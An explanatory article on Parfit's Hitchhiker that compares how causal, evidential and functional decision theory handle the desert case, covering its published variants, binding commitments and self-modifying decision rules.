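# Parfit's Hitchhiker in Causal and Logical Decision Theory

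## The desert case and the theories that disagree about it

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person should choose among possible acts. A traveller is dying in a desert. A driver stops and offers to take her to town if she will pay him when they get there. She has no money with her, and nothing can make her pay once they reach town. The driver is good at telling whether people will keep their word. He takes her if he thinks she will pay and otherwise drives on.

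In the desert the traveller would happily give up the money for a rescue, but she pays only after reaching town, when paying no longer gains her anything. If she would keep her money for that reason, she probably knows this already in the desert, so she cannot sincerely promise to pay, and the driver can tell. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a wiki entry by Academian and Heighn last revised in 2022, describes the general pattern as a later sacrifice that secures an earlier benefit.

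Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational traveller would pay. The case is named after the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who used it for a rather different purpose from today's.

### Parfit's text

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, casts himself as the traveller. He is driving through a desert at midnight when his car breaks down. He manages to stop the only other driver there, a stranger, and promises "a great reward" for a lift home, but he can pay it only on arrival. He is "transparent", meaning that he cannot lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", Parfit's term for someone who never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying the reward once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows that he would break the promise. Since he cannot hide this, the stranger knows it too, and Parfit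 is left in the desert for the night. Nobody dies in this version, and Parfit does not specify the amount of the reward.

The case comes from Parfit's examination of the Self-interest Theory, or S, which is a theory about rationality. Its central claim is that each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim: that his own life go as well as possible for him. According to S, it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. Parfit asked whether S could be self-defeating. He set aside people who pursue their own interest badly, such as a thief who keeps getting caught, because the fault there is the thief's. He focused on people who never act against their own interest and still end up worse off than they would have been with a different character.

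His first example is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She works until she collapses, but if that desire were weaker, she would find the work boring and be less happy overall. The example depends on the view that happiness is what makes a life go well. Someone who thinks a life goes well when the person's desires are fulfilled may deny that Kate harms herself. Parfit added the desert example for readers who hold this second view.

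Parfit considered whether the traveller could decide, while still in the desert, to keep his promise, since deciding this would be better for him. Parfit thought he could not. The traveller knows that paying will be worse for him once he is home, and that he never does what is worse for him. He therefore knows that he will not pay, and a person cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. If he *can* decide to pay, he must believe that he will not always be never self-denying. Assuming he would believe this only if it were true, Parfit concluded that the traveller does better by being trustworthy than by being never self-denying.

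Parfit called a theory with this feature indirectly self-defeating, but he did not count the feature against S, so by his account cases like the desert do not refute it. Under S, the traveller's aim is that his life go well. That aim does not include being never self-denying, even though S ranks this as the most rational disposition to have. If the traveller could make himself trustworthy, S would tell him to do so. Parfit gave the analogy of a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient stays and dies, the doctor's advice is not to blame. Parfit also accepted that it can be rational to acquire a disposition that leads to irrational acts. He did argue against S at length elsewhere, and Adams (1989), a review of the book, called the refutation of S a major unifying theme of the first three parts.

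### The later versions

The version now in circulation comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). The traveller is running out of water and close to death. Both he and the driver are perfectly selfish and reason flawlessly about their own advantage. The driver is Paul Ekman, a real psychologist who studies tiny involuntary facial movements, and he asks for $100 from a cash machine in town. The traveller says yes, but Ekman tells him that this is a lie and drives away.

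Parfit held the standard of rational action fixed and asked which character it would be good to have, whereas Yudkowsky blamed the standard. He took the traveller's death to follow from causal decision theory, the leading account among philosophers, and argued that an agent able to rewrite its own way of deciding would soon abandon that theory if it expected to meet such cases. He said he had worked out a replacement, which he called timeless decision theory. Since then, the debate has mostly been about whether the traveller should pay once she is in town.

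The figures became more consistent over the next few years. Yudkowsky raised the price to $1,000 in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a page for the explanatory website Arbital that he last edited in August 2016. In this version, the driver remarks that he cannot be bothered with the small claims court. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the driver need only be fairly good at reading faces, provided the traveller values the resulting change in her chance of survival at more than $1,000.

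The version that philosophers usually discuss is the one in Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation. Here the traveller must pay $1,000, death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. (They date the case to 1986, but it is already in the 1984 edition of Parfit's book.)

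Others have varied how accurately the driver predicts. In Greene's doctoral dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), the traveller has a 90% chance of rescue if she would pay and a 10% chance if she would not. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), the driver is right 70% of the time.

| Version | Price of the ride | Cost of staying behind | How the driver judges |
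|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit, 1984 | An unspecified "great reward" | A night in the desert | The traveller cannot lie convincingly |
| Yudkowsky, 2009 | $100 | Death, with no figure | Reads faces very well |
| Greene, 2013 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 90% chance of rescue for a payer, 10% for a refuser |
| Yudkowsky, 2016 | $1,000 | Death, with $1,000,000 as a suggested value | Reads faces very well |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Detects lies with 99% accuracy |
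| *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, 2020 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Right 70% of the time |

The dollar amounts represent how much the traveller cares about each outcome and need not be actual money. Greene's pair of percentages is a little more explicit than a single accuracy figure, because a driver can either leave behind someone who would have paid or give a ride to someone who won't. A single figure of "99%" is most naturally read as covering both kinds of error.

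### What the case holds fixed

Most real people would pay out of gratitude, to avoid shame, or because they worried about what the driver might do. Every theory allows that a traveller with strong enough reasons of this kind should act on them, so these reasons don't bear on the dispute. The case therefore comes with stipulations, some explicit in the published versions and others only implied.

- Traveller and driver meet once. This rules out paying today in order to get a lift next time.
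- Nobody can enforce the promise. Yudkowsky and Soares say so outright. Greene is stricter: the driver must be unable to impose any cost on the traveller as large as the $1,000, whether through a court or by some other means. Otherwise refusing would simply be the more expensive option.
- Nobody else finds out. Reputation is the usual reason for a selfish person to keep a promise, and Parfit himself observes that someone who benefits from looking trustworthy will often do best to keep his word for the sake of appearances. In the desert case there is no audience.
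- The traveller sets no value on honesty or on repaying people who help her. Yudkowsky's 2016 page handles this in a footnote, where he grants that readers would keep the promise because they are honest and then asks whether they would survive if they were ideally selfish. If keeping her word were worth more than $1,000 to her, she would pay on any theory.
- The driver cares only about his fee. He will not rescue her out of pity, and he has no interest in how she reasons beyond what it tells him about the money. Parfit says nothing of the kind about his stranger; the selfish driver is Yudkowsky's addition.
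- The traveller cannot tie her own hands. Greene imagines a drug or a device that would irrevocably commit her to paying. If she had one, she would face a different decision, namely whether to use it, and an ordinary calculation of costs and benefits might well favour doing so.

The last of these is easy to overlook. A traveller who could make a binding commitment could easily get out of the desert, and the theories would disagree much less.

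Parfit's driver can tell what the traveller believes about his own future conduct. But people change their minds, and a driver who wants his $1,000 cares about what the traveller will do in town, so the traveller's present beliefs matter only as a clue to that. Greene makes this point while comparing the desert with two other cases. In one, which the philosopher David Gauthier adapted from Hume, a farmer wants help with his harvest next week and can return the favour only a fortnight from now. In the other, from John Broome, a shepherd wants a wolf to let his flock pass in exchange for a lamb that he hands over afterwards. Parfit's driver detects beliefs, Gauthier's neighbour detects dispositions and Broome's wolf detects intentions. Greene argues that all three abilities stand in for reliable prediction of what the person will do. That seems right, and "a driver who reads faces" is best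 read as a driver who predicts well by looking at faces.

Parfit assumed complete transparency as an idealisation to simplify the argument. But he thought that we are all transparent to some degree, and that cheap, accurate lie detectors would make us more so.

### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

All the theories start from expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number representing how good the chooser considers it. To find an act's expected utility, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. In Parfit's example, an act has a nine-in-ten chance of bringing a benefit and a one-in-ten chance of causing a loss twice as large. Its expected utility is nine-tenths of the benefit minus two-tenths, or seven-tenths of the benefit. A rational person picks the act with the highest expected utility.

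That leaves open which probabilities belong in the sum. The probability of an outcome may depend on what she does, and "depend on" has more than one meaning. Newcomb's problem is the standard way to distinguish these meanings. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969.

A chooser faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already studied her and guessed which she will do. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor guessed that she would take it alone, and nothing if the predictor guessed that she would take both. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) sets out the conditions of the problem, several of which match those of the desert case. She plays once, cares only about the money, and has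 no reason to influence later predictions. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Nothing can alter the contents of the boxes once she begins to deliberate, and she has plenty of time to do so.

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news to learn she had done. In statistical terms, an evidential decision theorist rates an act by how strongly it correlates with good outcomes (Sjölander 2026, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*). Taking one box is very good news because it suggests that the predictor foresaw it and left a million. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates the expected payoffs for a chooser who is 95% confident in the prediction. They are £950,000 for one box (0.95 × 1,000,000) and £51,000 for both (0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000), so under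 EDT she should take only one box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that she should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences, or, in Sjölander's terms, that what counts is the effect the act will have. The opaque box is already full or already empty, and her choice now cannot change that. Taking both boxes gets her 1,001,000 instead of 1,000,000 if it is full, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. She gains 1,000 by taking both in either case, so under CDT she should do so however likely it is that the box is full. Schwarz adds that if a friend had seen inside the opaque box and could signal the better choice, the friend would signal her to take both, whatever was in the box.

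By Neal's count, the two camps have debated for fifty-seven years without reaching a consensus. He favours taking both boxes with any predictor that could be built today. But he thinks a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts, and that a causal decision theorist who might be the simulation should take one box.

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a newer family of theories that tremats a choice as the output of a decision algorithm, the rule that takes a person's beliefs, aims and observations and returns an act. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives the shared principle as "Choose as if controlling the logical output of your decision algorithm." That output can matter in more than one place. On this view, Newcomb's predictor did well because she had an accurate model of how the chooser decides, so the model returned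 earlier whatever the chooser's algorithm returns now. A logical decision theorist asks which output would be best given everything that goes along with it, and she takes one box.

In Newcomb's problem, a logical decision theorist acts as an evidential decision theorist would, but for a different reason. An evidential decision theorist gives weight to any correlation between her act and a good outcome, whatever explains it, while a logical decision theorist counts only correlations that run through the output of her algorithm.

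The three best-known members of the family are timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky announced in the 2009 post; updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation; and functional decision theory (FDT), the subject of the 2017 paper. The family is less complete than its rivals. According to Arbital's introduction, none of its members is clearly ahead of the others in every respect. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about what would follow if a fixed algorithm had returned a different output from the one it actually returns, and they call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

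Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem, but on the usual reading they agree about the desert case. Both hold that once the traveller is safely in town, she should keep her $1,000. A traveller who follows either theory therefore cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her to die. Logical decision theorists hold that she should pay, so a traveller who follows their theory can make the promise sincerely and get her ride.

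## Why the causal decision theorist breaks the promise

The traveller makes her last choice at the cash machine in town. What she can honestly tell the driver in the desert depends on what she expects to choose there, so it is easiest to start with that choice and work backwards. With the stakes from Yudkowsky and Soares, and death set at 0, a traveller who reaches town ends up with $1,000,000 if she keeps her money and $999,000 if she pays. All other figures follow from these stakes and the driver's accuracy.

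### The choice in town

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT as a formula. Someone who has observed x should choose the act a with the highest value of

E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

V is the utility of the outcome, and E denotes its expected value. "OBS = x" means she takes account of what she has observed. To use the "do" operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the causal decision theorist needs a diagram with an arrow from each event to the events it directly influences. She sets her own act to a, deletes the arrows leading into it, and follows the arrows leading out of it, updating whatever she reaches. Everything else stays as it was. In *Causal decision theories*, Yudkowsky describes the procedure without a diagram: she takes the universe as it will be when she acts, changes only the physical act, and runs the laws of physics forward.

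In the diagram for the desert case, the traveller's character, including her way of making decisions, influences both what the driver reads in her face and what she does later at the cash machine. The driver's reading determines whether she gets a ride, and the ride and the payment together determine how well off she is at the end. No arrow runs from the payment to the driver's reading, because the reading came first. When she supposes that she pays, she deletes the arrow from her character to the payment and leaves the driver's reading unchanged.

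In town she can see that she has already had her ride. She would have $999,000 if she paid and $1,000,000 if she refused, so under CDT she should refuse.

The driver's accuracy doesn't affect how a traveller who follows CDT compares paying with refusing. If he is right 99% of the time, she was very lucky to reach town, since he must have misread her, but the comparison comes out the same as it would if he were right 70% of the time. It comes out the same even if he never errs, although she then has to evaluate refusal by imagining that he made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the corresponding feature of CDT in Newcomb's problem as a serious flaw.

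The result also does not depend on her knowing that she is in town. Suppose she is delirious and has to authorise the payment without knowing whether the driver picked her up or left her in the desert. If p is the probability that he picked her up, and the payment goes through only if he did, authorising it is worth p × 999,000 and refusing is worth p × 1,000,000. Refusing is better for any p above zero, because p is the same whether she supposes that she authorises the payment or refuses it.

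Some causal decision theorists don't use diagrams. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, describes David Lewis's version of the theory. The chooser lists the causal situations she might be in, works out the expected utility of each act in each situation, and averages the results, weighted by her confidence in each situation. For the delirious traveller the situations are "he picked me up" and "he left me". Paying costs her $1,000 in the first and makes no difference in the second, so she refuses again. One would expect this, since Yudkowsky and Soares note that their own argument about CDT in Newcomb's problem needs only the causal independence of the act from the prediction, however a theorist represents it.

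### The refusal she can foresee

Back in the desert, the driver asks the traveller whether she will pay. She can already work out that she won't once she is in town, so if she says she will, she is lying.

Under CDT she should tell the lie anyway. Her answer, unlike her payment, comes before the driver's decision and can influence it. If she admits that she won't pay, he drives off and she gets $0. Suppose he is right 99% of the time about payers and refusers alike. If she says she will pay, there is a 1% chance that he believes her and takes her to town, where she keeps her money. Her expected payoff is therefore 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. A traveller who would pay can expect 0.99 × $999,000, or $989,010.

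Could she simply resolve to pay? Like Parfit's traveller, she can't, because she knows that she would drop the resolution on reaching town.

It may seem that what she lacks is willpower. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers people who invariably carry out whatever they plan, and finds that this ability would not help anyone who follows standard decision theory. If such a person's plan agrees with the theory, she does what she would have done without the willpower. If the plan conflicts with the theory, she can't carry it out and still count as a follower of the theory. (Defenders of what philosophers call resolute choice would say that she should stick to a good plan and that the theory is wrong to have her reconsider.)

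Even in the desert, the traveller regards the payment as a loss of $1,000 that brings her nothing, so she has not changed her mind when she refuses to pay in town. She would very much like the driver to believe that she will pay, but under CDT this is separate from the question of whether to pay.

### Why an evidential decision theorist refuses too

EDT has a similar formula, without the "do":

E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

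Here the chooser treats her own act as further evidence. She deletes no arrows, and asks how good an outcome she should expect given what she has seen and that she does a. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) extends this comparison to other theories, distinguishing them by which points in a causal diagram a chooser conditions on, as evidence, and which she intervenes on, as with "do".

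In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, this difference leads an evidential decision theorist to take one box. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, however, she refuses to pay, just as a causal decision theorist does. People who pay are mostly people whom drivers rescue, but by the time she chooses, she is in town and already knows that the driver rescued her, so paying can't be further evidence of it. Paying leaves her with $999,000 and refusing with $1,000,000, the same amounts as under CDT.

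Arntzenius uses a version of Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes to show how seeing the outcome changes Mary's preferences. Mary can take box A alone or boxes A and B together. Box B holds $1. Box A holds $10 if a predictor who is right 90% of the time predicted that she would take it alone, and is empty otherwise. Before she sees inside, the evidential expected utility is 9 for taking A alone and 2 for taking both. Suppose she types her choice into a computer, then sees the contents of the boxes before anyone acts on her instruction, when she is no longer quite sure what she typed. If A is empty, the expected utilities are now 0 for A alone and 1 for both. If A holds $10, they are 10 and 11. She will prefer taking both boxes whatever she sees, and she knows this beforehand.

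Arntzenius thinks this is a defect in EDT. He holds that acquiring evidence shouldn't change a rational person's desires in a direction she can predict. If her later self will differ only in being better informed, she should accept that self's preferences now. A causal decision theorist doesn't have this problem with Mary's boxes, because she prefers taking both from the start.

The evidential traveller's preferences reverse in the same way. In the desert, learning that she would pay on reaching town would be very good news, because her expectation would be $989,010 rather than $10,000. In town, it would be bad news, because she would lose $1,000. She can foresee the reversal, so she can't sincerely promise to pay either. She might even pay to avoid information. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook, contains an exercise in which Newcomb's predictor threatens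 to reveal what is in the closed box unless the chooser pays £100,000. Under EDT she should pay, because as long as she can't see inside, she will take one box, and that is strong evidence that the million is there.

The usual claim that EDT leads to refusal assumes that the agent gives refusing at least some probability. If she is certain that she will pay, she can't condition on refusing, because the formula is undefined for an act with probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that such acts drop out of consideration. An evidential decision theorist who arrived in town with this certainty would therefore pay, because she could evaluate no other act.

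### The price of a binding commitment

The standard case rules out binding commitments. Meacham defines the ability to bind oneself as having extra options. He pictures a person's successive choices as a branching tree. At each choice, a person who can bind herself has an additional act for every complete plan she might follow from there. Choosing one of these acts takes her straight to the outcome that someone who followed the plan would have reached. If the traveller could bind herself, the relevant extra act would come before the driver decides, and it would give her the outcome of someone who pays in town.

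Under CDT she should take the chance to commit. The commitment comes before the driver's reading and influences it, so intervening on the commitment with the do-operator raises her chance of a ride from 1% to 99%. Her expected value is $989,010 with the commitment and $10,000 without it. If she must pay for the commitment whether or not the driver takes her, she should accept a cost of up to $979,010 (0.99 × 999,000 − 10,000). If she pays only when she reaches town, the limit rises to about $988,899.

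The commitment is worth less when the driver predicts less accurately. If its cost is due whether or not the driver rescues the hitchhiker, the commitment is worth up to $799,100 under Greene's assumption that a payer has a 90% chance of rescue and a refuser 10%. If the driver is right only 70% of the time, it is worth up to $399,300.

The commitment only has to make refusing cost more than paying. Suppose the traveller can leave $2,000 with a friend, who will give it back only if she pays the driver. Refusing in town would then leave her with $998,000, which is less than the $999,000 she has if she pays. So she pays and gets her deposit back. Any penalty above $1,000 has this effect, and as long as it works she never incurs it.

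The timing of the commitment does matter. Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her prediction before the chooser is born. A causal decision theorist who can bind herself still takes both boxes and gets $1,000, because nothing she can do in her lifetime influences the prediction. Suppose, similarly, that the driver in the desert case made up his mind yesterday, after watching a recording of the traveller from which he could predict with 99% accuracy whether she would pay. A commitment made today can't influence his decision. If she follows CDT, she believes there is about a 1% chance that he has decided to take her, so committing herself would cost her $1,000 in 1% of cases, an expected loss of $10, and bring her nothing. She would therefore turn down the commitment even if it were free, although she would have paid up to $979,010 for it if the driver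 had not yet looked at her.

This limits a defence that might appeal to causal decision theorists, which is to blame the traveller's death on her inability to bind herself. In 2004, Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne made an argument of this kind about other cases where standard decision theory leads to disaster. They argued that those cases merely "exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". Meacham turns this into the general principle that an unwelcome result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for people who can't bind themselves. He then rejects the principle, but even someone who accepts it can use it to defend CDT only where the driver reads the traveller on the spot. If the driver judged her from yesterday's recording, she dies whether or not she can bind herself.

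### Rewriting the decision rule

Suppose the traveller could, while still in the desert, replace CDT with a rule that has her pay on arrival. This would influence the driver's reading just as a binding commitment would, so it is worth the same $979,010. But her reason for paying in town would be different. A traveller who left a deposit still follows CDT and pays because refusing has become more expensive, whereas one who replaced CDT could refuse without penalty and pays because she no longer follows it.

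So she would abandon CDT if she could, as Yudkowsky argued in 2009. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) use an example to answer what she would adopt instead. Someone is about to copy a computer program that follows CDT and have it play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

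Before it is copied, the program can rewrite itself as a cooperator. Its copy would then cooperate too, and the program would get 2 instead of 1, so under CDT it should rewrite itself. Now suppose that it misses this chance and that each player gets another one after the copying. By then the copy is a separate machine, which the program can't influence by changing itself. The program gains 1 by defecting whatever the copy does, so under CDT it should leave itself as it is. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

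The program's preferences are the same on both occasions, but what its choice can still influence has changed. Likewise, the traveller cares about the same things in the desert and in town, but in town she can no longer affect the driver's judgement.

Soares and Fallenstein derive from this the rule that a causal decision theorist would adopt. From the moment of rewriting onwards, she would act in whatever way would have looked best from her causal standpoint at that moment. She then does well in Newcomblike problems (those where other people act on information about how she decides) if they begin after the rewriting. She does as badly as ever in those that began earlier.

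Suppose the traveller rewrites her decision rule at noon. A driver who arrives at one o'clock and studies her face sees that she will pay, and she does. Another driver judged her at eleven and has only now returned with his car. Under the new rule, she would refuse to pay him. If he foresaw at eleven both the rewrite and her refusal, he leaves her where she is.

By noon the eleven o'clock driver's opinion is already fixed, so under CDT a promise to pay him looks like a small expected loss with no offsetting benefit. The traveller therefore can't justify a more generous rule at that point, even though making an exception for him may seem perverse when the rule is otherwise sensible.

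Soares and Fallenstein show with a blackmail case that this can be expensive. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy program's original source code. He can release a virus that will do $150 million of damage to the program and as much to himself, and that can be deactivated only if the program pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident of payment. The program can rewrite itself after he gets the code and before he decides. If it were going to rewrite itself to refuse payment, the researcher could work this out from the code and would not release the virus.

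Under CDT, however, the program treats the researcher's reasoning about the old code as independent of anything it does now. If the blackmail is coming anyway, paying costs $50 million less than refusing, so a commitment to refuse can only hurt. The program therefore declines to rewrite itself and pays the researcher $100 million. It would decline even if it had the chance before he obtained the code, because he would still base his prediction on the original version. Soares and Fallenstein add that if the program is sure enough that the researcher's simulated copy would decline too, it would spend $49 million to stop someone from installing the change. They say that EDT is unstable in a similar way, for similar reasons.

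Meacham, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, calls a decision rule self-recommending when, by its own standard, it is among the best rules to adopt. CDT is not self-recommending in Parfit's Hitchhiker, but philosophers disagree about whether a sound theory has to be.

### Changes to the payoffs

A causal decision theorist will also pay if refusing would cause her other losses totaling more than $1,000. These losses are effects of her refusal, so they lie downstream of her act in the diagram, and she counts them when she applies "do". In the illustrative figures below, any later losses from refusing are subtracted from its value.

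| What is different about the case | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The driver can sue, with a one-in-five chance of costing her $6,000 | $999,000 | $998,800 |
| She has a 1% chance of needing his help again, and refusing now makes him 20 percentage points less likely to give it | $999,000 | $998,002 |
| She would feel guilt that she would give $1,500 to avoid | $999,000 | $998,500 |
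| Keeping her word is worth $1,500 to her in itself | $1,000,500 | $1,000,000 |

In every row but the first, she pays in town. She knows this in the desert, says so truthfully, and probably gets her ride. So CDT does not imply that people should generally break promises, because it puts no limit on what a person may care about.

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Guilt is an unpleasant feeling that refusing to pay would cause, so a traveller who could prevent it with a pill might do so and keep the money. If she values keeping her word for its own sake, she thinks breaking it makes the outcome worse even if she would feel nothing, so the pill is of no use to her.

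These motives also have to last until she reaches the cash machine. If she is grateful at the roadside but knows the feeling will fade before she reaches town, she is back in the original case. If she has no conscience but can take a drug in the desert that will give her one, taking it is a binding commitment. The drug is worth taking only for its effect on the driver's decision, so it is useless if he made up his mind yesterday.

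If refusing to pay would bring guilt as bad as losing $600 and an expected $500 in legal trouble, neither alone would make her pay, but both together would. Such combinations are presumably why real hitchhikers are seldom in Parfit's position.

But a reason of this kind only makes her pay up to a certain price. Suppose that guilt would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,500, and the driver asks for $10,000 instead of $1,000. Once in town, her outcome would be worth $990,000 to her if she paid and $998,500 if she refused and felt guilty, so she would refuse. The driver can probably tell, and he leaves her in the desert, although she would gladly have given ten times as much to be rescued.

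## Why the logical decision theorist pays

A logical decision theorist pays the driver even if she feels no guilt and has left no deposit with a friend. She wants the same things as the causal decision theorist and agrees with her about how the physical world works. But when they consider refusing, the causal decision theorist imagines leaving the cash machine with an extra $1,000, while the logical decision theorist imagines a history in which the driver saw that she would refuse and left her in the desert.

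### The argument step by step

Published versions of the argument usually take only a few sentences. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. The traveller chooses by means of a decision algorithm. Given her beliefs, her aims and the observation "I am in town", this algorithm has exactly one output, either "pay" or "refuse".
2. That output determines whether she pays in town.
3. The same output determines what she can foresee in the desert about her conduct in town. What she foresees shows in her face, and the driver acts on it.
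4. Each possible output therefore belongs to a whole history. If the output is "pay", the driver probably takes her to town and she ends up $1,000 poorer. If it is "refuse", he probably drives off and she dies.
5. She should compare these histories and return the output that belongs to the better one.
6. The history in which she pays is much better, so she should pay.

The claim that the algorithm has one output means that it can't return one answer today and another tomorrow from the same inputs. The traveller may still be working out what that output is. Yudkowsky and Soares think that some randomness in how she decides would weaken the tie between her act and the prediction but not remove it.

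The third step is complicated because the traveller sees different things in the desert and in town. The driver questions her in the desert, but he wants to know what she will do once she is at a cash machine in town. She therefore has to forecast, while still in the desert, what her algorithm would return in town. If she knows herself well, her forecast is right, and if the driver reads faces well, he detects it. An accuracy of 99% has to allow for errors in both her forecast and his reading of her face. Critics doubt that a real driver's judgement would depend on her algorithm in this way, but the argument assumes that it does.

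A causal decision theorist agrees that travellers who would pay nearly always live and that those who would refuse nearly always die, but she rejects the instruction to compare whole histories. The driver has already made his decision by the time the traveller chooses, and the causal decision theorist thinks a choice should be judged only by what it brings about. The logical decision theorist therefore needs a reason for letting the driver's decision vary with the traveller's choice.

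### Two calculators doing the same sum

Yudkowsky and Soares explain that reason with an example about calculators. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too, even if the two machines have quite different designs. She can't be certain, since she may have misread the display or a cosmic ray may have hit a circuit. The answers agree because both calculators are doing the same sum, and neither has to send the other a signal.

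Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. A predictor's mental model or notes on scratch paper are enough for this, as long as they accurately represent the chooser's decision function. The predictor doesn't need an exact copy of her mind. In the desert case, the traveller computes her decision function when she stands at the cash machine. In the desert, she tries to work out the same result in advance, and the driver reads her forecast from her face.

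Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of this relation. A scribe in Paris who copies down whatever her calculator displays would have written something different if the display had been different. Correlation alone isn't enough. Suppose the scribe's calculator is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. If she had bought a green calculator instead, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

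Yudkowsky and Soares argue that subjunctive dependence does not require a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share some history, so they imagine humans and aliens who discover arithmetic independently and build calculators on different sides of the universe. These calculators would also give the same answer to the same sum, and it would be odd to look for an event that made them agree. The desert case doesn't need such an example, because the traveller's character is a common cause of her expression and her later act. Causal and logical decision theorists disagree about whether she should imagine her character being different when she imagines acting differently.

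An accurate prediction is not enough to establish the dependence. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper that defends FDT, describes a case where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the predictor looks only at eye colour. His prediction would have been the same whatever the chooser's algorithm returned, so a blue-eyed functional decision theorist takes both boxes. Similarly, the driver in the desert might look only at the traveller's boots, because he has noticed that people in sturdy boots tend to keep their promises. However good his record, she should keep her money when they reach town, because her boots would have been the same if her algorithm had returned "refuse".

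Yudkowsky and Soares say that the payment does not reach back in time to change the driver's mind. A functional decision theorist who understands physics knows that information cannot travel backwards, so she doesn't believe that any signal passes from the cash machine to the desert. Similarly, if one calculator finishes adding 6288 and 1048 an hour before the other, the slower machine has not influenced the faster one. Their sum is not an event that happens when somebody works it out. On this view, neither is the output of the traveller's algorithm for "I am in town", so it can bear on what happens in the desert at noon as well as on what happens in town at one o'clock.

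*Cheating Death in Damascus* concludes that a prediction may depend on the chooser's algorithm even if the predictor made it before she was born. A causal decision theorist would turn down even a free commitment to pay the driver who made up his mind yesterday after watching a recording. If he could tell from the recording what her algorithm would return, a logical decision theorist pays him, just as she would pay a driver who reads her on the spot.

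This way of reasoning has a problem. If the traveller's algorithm returns "pay", it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. To consider refusing, she therefore has to suppose something logically impossible and ask what else would then be different. Yudkowsky and Soares consider one way around this, in which she asks what would happen if she used some other decision function. But the driver predicts the function she actually has. For his prediction to change as it should, she would have to imagine him judging her as if her actual function behaved like the substitute, which is the impossible supposition she was trying to avoid.

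They regard the difficulty as technical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because mathematicians do not yet know whether the conjecture is true, while a traveller who has thought the matter through knows that her algorithm returns "pay".

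### What FDT changes in the formula

Under FDT, someone who has observed x should choose the act a with the highest value of

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

As before, V is the utility of the outcome and E is its expected value. P stands for her probabilities and G for a diagram of what depends on what. FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in her picture of the world that represents what her decision procedure returns given P, G and the observation x.

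Functional decision theory uses the same "do" operator as CDT but applies it to a different variable. The slogan in *Cheating Death in Damascus* is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." A causal decision theorist sets ACT, a physical fact about what her body does, whereas a functional decision theorist sets a logical fact about what her decision function returns, and her physical act follows from it.

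The formula is self-referential because the traveller consults a model containing a variable for the result of that consultation. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is harmless. She can have a variable for the result without yet knowing its value, and a 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

The diagram G is a more serious problem. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that takes any logical statement and determines what else would hold if it were true, but they do not know how to define one. They therefore assume that the chooser already has a diagram that includes the logical connections, and apply the causal operator to it. Causal decision theorists also start from a diagram, but Pearl has explained how to find causal connections by observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for subjunctive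 dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

In the causal diagram of the desert case, the traveller intervenes on the payment, so nothing about the driver changes. In Arbital's sketch of the diagram for a logical decision theorist, one node represents what her algorithm returns when she sees that she is in town. One arrow runs from this node to the driver's prediction, and another to what she does at the cash machine. The prediction leads to the driver's decision about the ride, which determines whether she reaches the cash machine. A separate node represents what her algorithm returns if she is left in the desert, where she can decide only how to spend her last hours.

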